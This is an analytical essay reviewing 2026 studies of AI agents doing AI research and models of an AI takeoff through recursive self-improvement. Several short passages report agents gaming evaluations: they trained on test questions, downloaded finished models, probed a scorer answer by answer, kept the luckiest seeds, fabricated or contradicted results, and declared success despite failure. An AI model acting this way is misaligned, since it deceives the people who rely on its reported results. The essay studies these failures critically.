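*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small pretrained model and asked it to raise the model's score on one benchmark by further training. The agent had one GPU, ten hours and access to the web, but no starter code or data. The study used four models and seven benchmarks, which ranged from school arithmetic to health advice. The researchers compared the agents' scores with those of the official versions, which the models' developers had post-trained.

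In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma 3 4B to write Python functions. The agent began training on 203,000 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours, but training timed out after nearly six. With four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples. It then fixed a missing configuration file and trained again on 30,000 examples, which raised the score from zero to 37 per cent. The model usage cost $4.62.

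The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent across all the tests, compared with 7.5 per cent for the untrained models and 51.1 per cent for the official ones. Clark gives 25 to 28 per cent for the top systems in April 2026 and says agents achieved about half the improvement that people did. That comparison may overstate the agents' progress, because the untrained models reached 18.1 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples. A large part of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected format.

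Agents beat the official models on a few narrow targets. One trained Gemma to 89 per cent on function calling (writing correct commands for other software). Google's version scored 67 per cent, though Google was training a general-purpose model. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model, and Rank and colleagues gave those runs the untrained model's score.

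Newer agents are much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, which scored 4.5 per cent untrained and 44.8 per cent in its official version. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 36.5 per cent, closing 79 per cent of the gap, while Claude Opus 4.8 closed 65 per cent. The version trained by GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official one at function calling and came close on science and health, but scored only 13.6 per cent on creative writing, compared with the official version's 49.2 per cent.

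Agents rarely change their approach during a run, even when it is going badly. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 runs from the benchmark. They counted a new training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages as a change of strategy, and smaller adjustments, such as a new learning rate, as execution. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of successive experiments (2.1 per cent) involved a change of strategy. The starting approach depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of a model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex usually began by adjusting only a small number.

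Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for its results, a library of training recipes and a second agent that assessed each trained model. With this help, it closed 75 per cent of the gap to the official model on three of the benchmarks, up from 49 per cent. It followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution, but none of the 21 that meant changing strategy. On the coding benchmark, it noted in its journal that its current method had stopped improving, and it wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never launched it.

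The researchers also had a person tell the agent once, midway through a run, to switch strategy. It scored up to 17.4 percentage points higher than a copy that continued from the same point with the same remaining budget. The agent could carry out a different strategy but did not switch on its own. People with only ten hours might also stick to their first plan. Training may remove this weakness, and developers are already building tools for this. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of practice tasks from which a model can learn post-training directly.

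### Falling returns on NanoGPT

Small models that nobody has trained for a task leave a lot of room for improvement, but METR (2026) tested agents on a program that people had been improving for almost two years. The program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the record fell from about 45 minutes to under two. Using interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates, METR calculated that each further one per cent improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 in wages.

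METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for model usage and GPU time, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 improved on the starting record by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000.

METR describes each agent by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same gain. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. The horizon depends on how much it costs people to achieve a gain, so METR calculated it under three assumptions about that cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost gives the agent's gain at that budget.

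| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Opus 4.8 gained 1.3 per cent from its first $3,300 and hardly anything after that, which is the plateau that the apple-picking model predicts. (The $14,400 is more than METR planned to spend on a run, so it presumably rests on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more.) For humans, the cost of a one per cent gain stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although METR doubts that this would continue over a wider range.

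Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, because the agents had 32 GPUs constantly available and probably used them inefficiently. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would reach the plateau at lower cost but would not raise it. The record was also harder to improve because it already included some AI-generated changes. Clark reports a far larger gain on an Anthropic test, in which Claude Mythos Preview made a different small training program 52 times faster. A person takes four to eight hours to make that program four times faster. It probably had much more room for improvement than the record did.

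METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the agents' changes. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own training runs. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by shortening the training schedule and giving a larger share of it to the last stage. The maintainer rejected other changes as brittle, such as one that froze part of the network when the loss came within 0.001 of the target. The acceptable changes accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer said most of them were "fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for other models. People in the same contest had invented the Muon optimiser, which did prove useful elsewhere.

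The study is already somewhat out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study leaves out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, which would lengthen its horizon if true.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Post-training and the speedrun reward better use of known methods. Weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model when only a less capable one can mark its work, is a real research problem, but a program can still score the answer. People might face this problem if they one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

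In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's judgements. The weak model, with half a billion parameters, judged which of two chat replies was better, and was often wrong. The agents had to use these judgements to train a model with four billion parameters, and make it as accurate as if it had learned from correct ones. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct judgements. If those accuracies were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that got the strong model to 75 per cent would score 0.75.

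Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The effort was unequal, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and were free to invent methods. They could also submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

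The agents explored widely only with human guidance. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few families, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. When each agent started from a different, loosely described direction, the team kept exploring, improved faster and finished with a higher score. *Athanor* (2026) describes a similar convergence in a team of post-training agents that all settled on the same body of training text.

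Within a research direction, though, the agents had an advantage over the searches in the previous section. An evolutionary search uses only an idea's score, so it may drop a good idea that failed because of a bad setting. An agent can read the training log, fix the setting and try again. In early trials, Wen and colleagues also found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps. These agents rushed untested ideas into full experiments instead of running a small test first.

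The methods only partly carried over to new conditions. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then used Anthropic's production training system to test, on Claude Sonnet 4, a method that had earlier scored 0.78. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They tried only one way of getting judgements out of the larger model, and suspect it was not the right one. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the method, but the agents have still succeeded only on small models.

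### Two unpublished papers

Most questions in AI research don't come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked one of the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

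One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its examples. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and separate credit for GPUs. It could start helper agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewing tools.

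The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to handle logistics, such as fixing a bug in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

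The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the experiments bizarre and thought the choices had been made after the fact to suit the results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. Both found the writing nearly impossible to understand.

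The agents' first ideas resembled the ones the human researchers had begun with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial data sets and dropped them at the first poor result. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never changed course again, and it wrote a paper arguing that the detector was impossible. Africa noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

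The AI reviewing tools found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the experiments. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas. It found a realistic data set, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

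This evidence has several limitations. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A software bug repeatedly wiped part of the agents' working memory. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues say some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which may have affected how they interpreted the logs. Nobody knows how well a person would have done in six days, since the original authors had months, but lack of time does not explain why the agents stopped exploring so early.

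A larger test found similar weaknesses. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports 135 submissions from nine agents working on the research problems of 15 papers. Almost all scored zero under the strict standard for a whole paper. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its own code, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant dishonesty, partly because the main agent had instructions to check its helpers' work and caught five false or invented results.

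### What reviewers accept

At least one AI-written paper has passed peer review. Yutaro Yamada and colleagues built The AI Scientist-v2, a system that comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. They submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a 2025 conference, where the reviewers did not know which submissions an AI had written. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. That paper reported that a method for improving how networks generalise had not worked, which suited a workshop on negative results. The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of its submissions, so the threshold was not high.

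Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four research attempts by a team of six AI agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the paper from the fourth. Among other problems, the agents fell back on defaults from their training data, declared success despite obvious failure and chose experiments badly. Kirgis and colleagues also saw agents choose experiments badly, but theirs gave up more readily than they declared success.

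An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers a system submitted. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Reviewers don't usually criticize AI-generated research ideas as unoriginal. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked specialists in language processing to rate research ideas without knowing who had written them. The specialists rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but slightly less feasible. In a follow-up study, researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out ideas assigned to them at random. After the ideas had been carried out, reviewers' ratings of the model's ideas fell much more than their ratings of the human ones.

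The other tests fit this pattern. Africa gave the personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark either paper received on any aspect of the work. In *Into the Unknown*, agents from companies that keep their models private met the requirements on literature and originality in 61 of 90 submissions, but they were much worse at making the research work.

### Does any result count as a new paradigm?

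A result can seem new to a reviewer without being a new paradigm. The agents in PostTrainBench applied published methods, which was all the task required. The changes to NanoGPT saved about a percentage point of training time, and many of them suited only that program. The agents that wrote papers produced some minor findings that interested the original researchers. For instance, the personas agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

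The weak-to-strong methods come closest to a new paradigm. If one of them worked on the largest models, developers could train models on tasks that people can't mark reliably, and would be less limited by the supply of human judgement. That could well count as a new input to scale. The methods combine older techniques. For example, one that scored 0.93 finds a signal inside the strong model that tracks the truth, uses it to decide which of the weak model's judgements to trust, and then improves the strong model by evolutionary search. But reasoning models also combined older techniques, so this doesn't rule out a new paradigm. No method has yet shown a gain that holds at scale, including in the one production trial.

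All of these results so far are recombination or optimisation, but so is nearly all human research. Gundlach and colleagues' account of a decade of progress contains one or two conceptual leaps, and people wrote a huge number of papers in that time. The open-ended tests above add up to about 145 attempts. Even if none of them produced a new paradigm, the true success rate could still be as high as two per cent, which would be far above the human rate. The attempts also overlapped, since nine agents worked on each problem in the largest test. People had chosen every problem in advance, and a task such as building a detector for unusual tables was unlikely to lead to a new paradigm.

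The tests provide more evidence about whether agents could recognise a new paradigm if they came across one. Agents in the post-training runs kept using approaches that had stopped working, while those writing papers abandoned their best ideas after one weak experiment. In both cases, the agents misjudged how much they could conclude from their results. When DeepSeek's method failed on small models, its researchers tried larger ones. An agent that behaved like those Kirgis and colleagues tested would probably have instead written a paper explaining why the method could not work.

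## How takeoff models represent research taste

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run hundreds of experiments in six days but learned little from them. A forecast of how fast AI would improve if such agents did all the research has to quantify this weakness. Forecasters have done so in several ways, which is part of why their results differ.

### What a takeoff model computes

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing AI research about as well as people to doing it far better than anyone. A takeoff model is a program that simulates this period by repeating four steps:

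1. Add up the research effort that comes from people, AI systems and the compute available for experiments.
2. Calculate how much this effort raises algorithmic efficiency, usually with the idea-production equation.
3. Multiply efficiency by training compute to get effective compute.
4. Estimate how good an AI with that much effective compute would be at research, and return to step 1.

The result is a curve of AI capability over time. If each round of improvement adds more to research ability than the next round needs, the curve bends upwards. Otherwise progress slows until the company gets more compute or people. Forecasters don't know the right inputs, so they run the program many times with different values and report how often each outcome occurs.

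The models differ most in the fourth step because there is no accepted formula for how much an AI's research ideas improve when its effective compute grows tenfold.

### Tasks and parallel workers

Two early takeoff models were Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model and Epoch AI's GATE, which also follows how AI affects the wider economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that both split AI research and development into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute an AI needs to do all of them than to do the first 20 per cent. For example, if AI can do 20 per cent of the tasks at 10^27 FLOP and all of them at 10^31, the models move tasks from people to AI as effective compute rises through those four orders of magnitude.

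A model like this can only represent choosing a research direction as one more task, probably near the end of the list. People do it until AI crosses the threshold, and then AI does it. The share of automated tasks can't rise above 100 per cent, so it can't represent ideas that are better than any human's. Neither model is presented as a good description of the period after full automation.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) focused on that later period in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without extra compute, and expressed every gain as extra parallel workers. For example, if better software lets the same AI run on half the compute, a company can run twice as many copies on its existing chips. They raised their estimates to account for AI systems also becoming more capable, but still expressed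 this gain as extra workers.

Idea quality is awkward to convert into an equivalent number of workers. Suppose that each doubling of the number of workers raises research output by only 41 per cent. An AI whose experiments are each worth twice as much would double output, which would otherwise take four times as many workers. Now suppose that a fixed supply of compute limits research to five times its current speed, however many workers are added. No number of workers could then match an AI whose experiments are each worth ten times as much.

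Ho and Whitfill made a similar criticism for Epoch AI, noting that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. They also showed how much these models depend on compute. The models' key quantity is r, the return to research. If doubling research inputs doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and a value above 1 means that progress by AI researchers feeds on itself. Using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, they assumed that software efficiency tripled each year while spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight and got an r of about 0.96.

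That figure applies when all the inputs grow together. If only the number of AI workers grows and compute stays fixed, the return falls to a third of that, about 0.3, which is far too low for runaway progress. Better taste could avoid this limit, because extra workers compete for the same compute, while better-chosen experiments teach more per run. This is the main reason to give taste its own variable.

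### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and others at the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It uses the same formulas throughout, but its developers divide the results into three stages because different factors dominate as AI improves.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff. Under the developers' definition, if the project had this AI today and let it use up to five per cent of the project's compute, the project could remove all its human coders and still go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

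The second stage runs from there to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researcher. AI has already taken over the coding, so humans contribute only by choosing and interpreting experiments. The length of the stage depends on how much the faster coding speeds up research overall, how good the AI's taste is when it takes over the coding, and how quickly that taste improves.

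In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The milestones in this stage are defined relative to human ability. For example, a Superintelligent AI Researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the median one. Simulations of this stage range from superintelligence within months to an improvement loop that stalls until it gets more compute.

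Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarised the equations in a comment on the developers' announcement. Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, the rate at which the project completes experiments. Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which can only partly replace each other. So even unlimited coding labour would raise research speed by a finite factor, though the 90 per cent range for that factor is 2 to 201.

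Taste is the value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median human researcher has a taste of 1. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, had a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplied taste by about 1.5. The AI's taste rises by a fixed number of these standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The AI replaces weaker human researchers as it passes them, and the project's overall taste is the average across everyone left.

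In these models, a team whose experiments are twice as valuable makes the same progress as a team of ordinary taste that runs twice as many. The models don't specify what makes an experiment valuable. A valuable experiment might find a learning rate that happens to work, or it might be the first test of a network that doesn't process text in order.

### When better taste is enough by itself

The developers call one possible outcome a taste-only singularity. In this case, AI research speeds up without limit because each generation of AI chooses better experiments than the last, even with no further gains in coding and no extra compute.

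The condition for this follows from the idea-production equation. Let T be taste, X experiment throughput and A algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt = T × X × A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives its growth rate, T × X / A^β. Suppose throughput and training compute are fixed, so that effective compute rises only when A does, and taste doubles m times for every doubling of efficiency. If m is 0.5, for example, efficiency has to double twice for taste to double once. Under these assumptions, T is proportional to A^m, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(m−β).

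If m is larger than β, the exponent is positive and progress speeds up as efficiency rises. If m is smaller, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, and progress slows. If the two are equal, growth is steady.

The same equation determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Taste, and with it the speed of research, doubles each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2^(1/m). By the end of that rise, the growth rate of efficiency has changed by a factor of 2^(1−β/m). The next doubling needs the same proportional rise, so it takes 2^(β/m−1) times as long as the previous one.

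The first two rows of the table are simplified illustrations with invented inputs. The third uses a β of 0.315 and an m of 0.248, matching the numbers in the developers' calculation, 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1). The last column assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| Case | β | m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 1 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.2 years |
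| Accelerating | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |
| AI Futures Model, median inputs | 0.315 | 0.248 | 1.21 | 6.7 years |

Ten doublings make research about a thousand times as fast. In the accelerating case, the total time never exceeds about ten months, no matter how many more doublings follow. Real research would run into limits long before that, so the full model includes a ceiling on taste.

The median result is close to the dividing line. With those inputs, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one about 24 per cent harder but improves the AI's taste by only about 19 per cent. Taste takes about four doublings of efficiency to double once, and by then the shortfall has compounded to about 20 per cent. This β is not comparable with the one earlier in the report, because the AI Futures Model already discounts research effort for duplicated work and scarce compute.

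In the simulations, successive doublings got faster in 38 per cent of runs. In 17 per cent, each doubling took less than 0.7 times as long as the last. That is about the rate in the same group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The developers attribute most of the difference between the two models' results to a less optimistic estimate of how quickly AI taste improves.

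Progress in a model run can be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the full model also lets compute grow. If training compute doubles every year while throughput stays fixed, the equation above, with the median inputs, eventually settles into steady growth of about 13-fold a year in efficiency. That is much faster than today's estimated rate, even though the loop cannot accelerate by itself. The closer m is to β, the more each year of compute growth raises efficiency.

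With Lifland's inputs, the median simulation took about five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. His own estimate, after adjusting for the model's omissions, was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was 18 months. Lifland's estimate was shorter mostly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also expected projects with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute, which the model doesn't represent either.

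### Which inputs anyone has measured

The developers say that only some of their inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Estimates of the gap between top and median researchers rest mostly on opinion, since nobody has given a few hundred researchers the same compute and the same problem and measured how much each learned per experiment. The developers asked 12 people how the value of taste rises across the human range. The answers suggested that each standard deviation is worth about as much near the top as nearer the middle, which supports the shape of the curve, but the developers advise taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt".

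The estimate of how fast AI taste improves is based on more data, but the data come from measures of other things. The developers looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on those measures and assumed that taste would follow a similar path. According to the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, early results from P-Zero Research's test of taste itself persuaded Lifland to raise his median estimates for both the speed at which AI taste improves and the gap between researchers. Halstead, who had not published his own inputs before, chose higher figures for both, and Kokotajlo already had a higher figure for the speed.

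The update does not give new odds of a taste-only singularity, so the table shows a rough calculation of how far these changes move the result. The calculation assumes that Lifland's earlier pair of estimates produced the December median and that β stayed at 0.315. The taste slope measures how quickly AI's research taste improves on the human scale.

| Estimates | Taste slope | Top-to-median gap | Implied m | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
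|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

On this calculation, Lifland's inputs still imply a loop that slows down, while his two colleagues' inputs imply one that speeds up, even though all three worked on the same model with much the same evidence. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on differences in judgement that no existing experiment can settle, so the 38 per cent is better understood as a summary of the developers' uncertainty than as a measured probability.

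The August version also made very fast takeoffs less likely by simulating the training run that a project needs before it can use a better algorithm. In the old model, a better algorithm improved the AI immediately.

The last input, β, has the longest data series, but Ho and Whitfill found the data poor. One of their estimates for language models measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections that the transformer took from computer vision. Estimates that use only the staff and compute of AI companies leave out academic work. The measure of output is worse, because researchers have only an average growth rate for efficiency and must assume that the rate was constant.

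Scale-dependent innovations may also bias estimates of β. If much of the measured growth in efficiency came from growing compute, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, research effort achieved less than the record implies. The true β would then be higher and a taste-only singularity less likely.

### Where a new paradigm would go

The AI Futures Model represents efficiency and research taste each as a single number that rises smoothly, so nothing in it corresponds to a specific breakthrough like the transformer. A new paradigm could appear only as a period of faster progress, and a shortage of new paradigms only as slower progress.

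If techniques follow S-curves, a loop could accelerate on a fresh technique and then stall when that technique stopped yielding improvements, even if the average β looked favourable. The simulations don't include this case because they keep β constant throughout a run, so each run either speeds up or slows down until it reaches the limits.

Kokotajlo himself suggested another way when discussing how to extrapolate METR's time horizons. He wondered whether to treat new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes. Suppose that chance is 20 per cent with human researchers. If automated research makes the whole search for new paradigms five times as fast, the chance within a year rises to about 67 per cent. If agents only speed up work on existing techniques, it stays at 20 per cent. Both cases could produce the same smooth curve for several years, and a model without paradigms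 would represent them identically.

Using a single number for taste similarly obscures the difference between tuning and choosing new directions. Suppose a project spends 90 per cent of its experiments on tuning and ten per cent on new directions, and its AI becomes ten times better at choosing what to tune but no better at choosing directions. Average taste rises from 1 to 9.1, and the model would show a ninefold gain in research effort. That gain would be real, but only until the tuning ran out. The agents in the post-training tests described earlier roughly fit this profile, since they constantly adjusted settings but hardly ever changed strategy.

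Kwa had another objection to the average. He thought the top 0.3 per cent of researchers probably contribute more than they do in the model, because they set directions for everybody else. In a project of 1,000 people with an average taste of 1, replacing one of them with somebody whose taste is 3.7 raises the average by less than 0.3 per cent. That increase is implausibly small if the new researcher proposes the transformer. Kwa also doubted that the curve holds far above the human range. On that curve, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas about 50 times as good.

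The developers accepted part of this criticism. They said they had planned to replace the average but ran out of time, and that a more faithful treatment would be complicated because the model would have to track how much compute each researcher controls. They also said the model ignores ways in which human and AI taste might complement each other. On the curve, they said the ceiling on taste makes growth slower than exponential in practice, and that the exponential is a good approximation only around the human range.

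Another commenter questioned whether taste should depend on effective compute alone. The commenter described taste as rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, directly or through textbooks and experts, and that lose value as the field changes. For example, some of what researchers had spent years learning about LSTMs would have become useless after 2017. On this view, a new paradigm would temporarily reduce everyone's taste, including the AI's, and recovery would depend on how much the AI learned from each new experiment. Data efficiency would then matter much more than it does in the model.

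The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides research into three parts: throughput, the ability to learn general lessons from an experiment, and skill in choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model combines the last two into taste. This is reasonable if they improve together, but an agent could be good at choosing between two proposed experiments and still misread the result, as some agents in the open-ended tests did.

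If Kokotajlo is right that automation would soon bring the missing paradigm shifts, their absence from the equations matters little, because the smooth curve already represents an accelerated mixture of tuning and new ideas. But this is an assumption of the model, so the model's results can't be evidence for it. He also wrote in December that he trusted the model less for takeoff speed than for the date of the first milestones, and that arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better input values.

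### A model without taste

Kwa later built his own version, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), which he wrote up in about 15 hours. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and no variable for taste. Kwa thinks the early stages of research taste are continuous with the planning that coding already requires, and he deliberately ignores anything beyond that.

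In Kwa's model, AI automates a share of research tasks and people do the rest. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent, which makes their labour ten times as effective. At 99 per cent, it is 100 times as effective. But research output rises much less than effective labour, because experiments also need compute. Across the ranges Kwa considers, a hundredfold rise in effective labour multiplies research output by between about 1.6 and 5.

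The share f rises towards 100 per cent along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches it. Going from 50 to 73 per cent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on the parameter values. The curve gives the model its own version of the taste-only condition. When automation is nearly complete, each doubling of efficiency cuts the work left for people by a fixed proportion, which raises research output by a steady percentage. For all values in Kwa's ranges, that percentage is smaller than the rise in difficulty, so the loop never accelerates unless inputs grow.

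In most of Kwa's simulations, research output grew 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. He concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. He says his model covers the approach to full automation, not the takeoff afterwards. If superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his model predicts.

Kwa's main objection to the larger model is about time horizons. The December version used METR's time-horizon trend to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. One input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the previous one, and he found that changing this input could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine that input precisely, since it is unclear what it means for an AI to have a time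 horizon of three years. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the time horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Small changes to the same input also altered the length of takeoff, which puzzled Kwa because time horizon is supposed to matter only in the first stage. To find out why, one of the developers raised the input until the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040, which gave a takeoff of four years and two months. Takeoff was the same length when the developer instead slowed the current time-horizon trend until the Automated Coder arrived in December 2039. The input therefore seems to affect the length of takeoff mainly by delaying its start until compute is growing more slowly, although the developer later noted that it can also change how gradually coding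 tasks become automatable.

The developers have since conceded much of Kwa's point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" and added two alternatives, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. That is mildly reassuring, but the developers chose the inputs for each method by judgement and admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The alternatives also only help estimate when takeoff starts, not whether taste improves fast enough to sustain it.

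The group's latest forecast has moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, mainly because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. METR estimated the speed of progress as a whole, so its estimate doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better research taste and how much from faster coding.

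Kwa's model covers paradigms more explicitly than the larger one does, but only in a caveat. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless governments or companies slow AI down or progress hits a wall. He describes a wall as slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, no breakthroughs in architecture, and no new way for companies to turn spending into better models. Developers have so far scaled pretraining, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the compute models use while answering. He thinks one or two more such inputs could keep progress going. Each would be a new paradigm by this report's definition, and his equations assume they will arrive.

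## How fast research accelerates if AI improves only some parts of it

Cunningham and colleagues can show what happens if AI speeds up tuning and engineering but not the search for new paradigms, because they start from one feedback loop and work out what follows when part of it weakens. Neither the AI Futures Model nor Kwa's simpler version can show this.

### The core feedback loop

Suppose an AI company finds a more efficient way to train. Its next model is better, researchers who use that model get more done, and they find the next improvement sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop with three numbers:

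- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent. (It is λ/β in the idea-production equation.)
- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a company gets done for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The response of capability to efficiency is how many index points a one per cent gain in efficiency adds.

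The strength of the loop is the product of these three factors. If it is above one, progress keeps speeding up even when staff and compute stop growing.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of the three quantities. Using the threefold growth rates described earlier, they set the return to research at one. They also estimate that each one per cent increase in effective compute has added about 0.065 points to the index. For the product of the three to reach one, each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, the threshold mentioned earlier. At that rate, a one per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by one per cent and produces another one per cent gain in efficiency, so each round of improvement is as large as the last.

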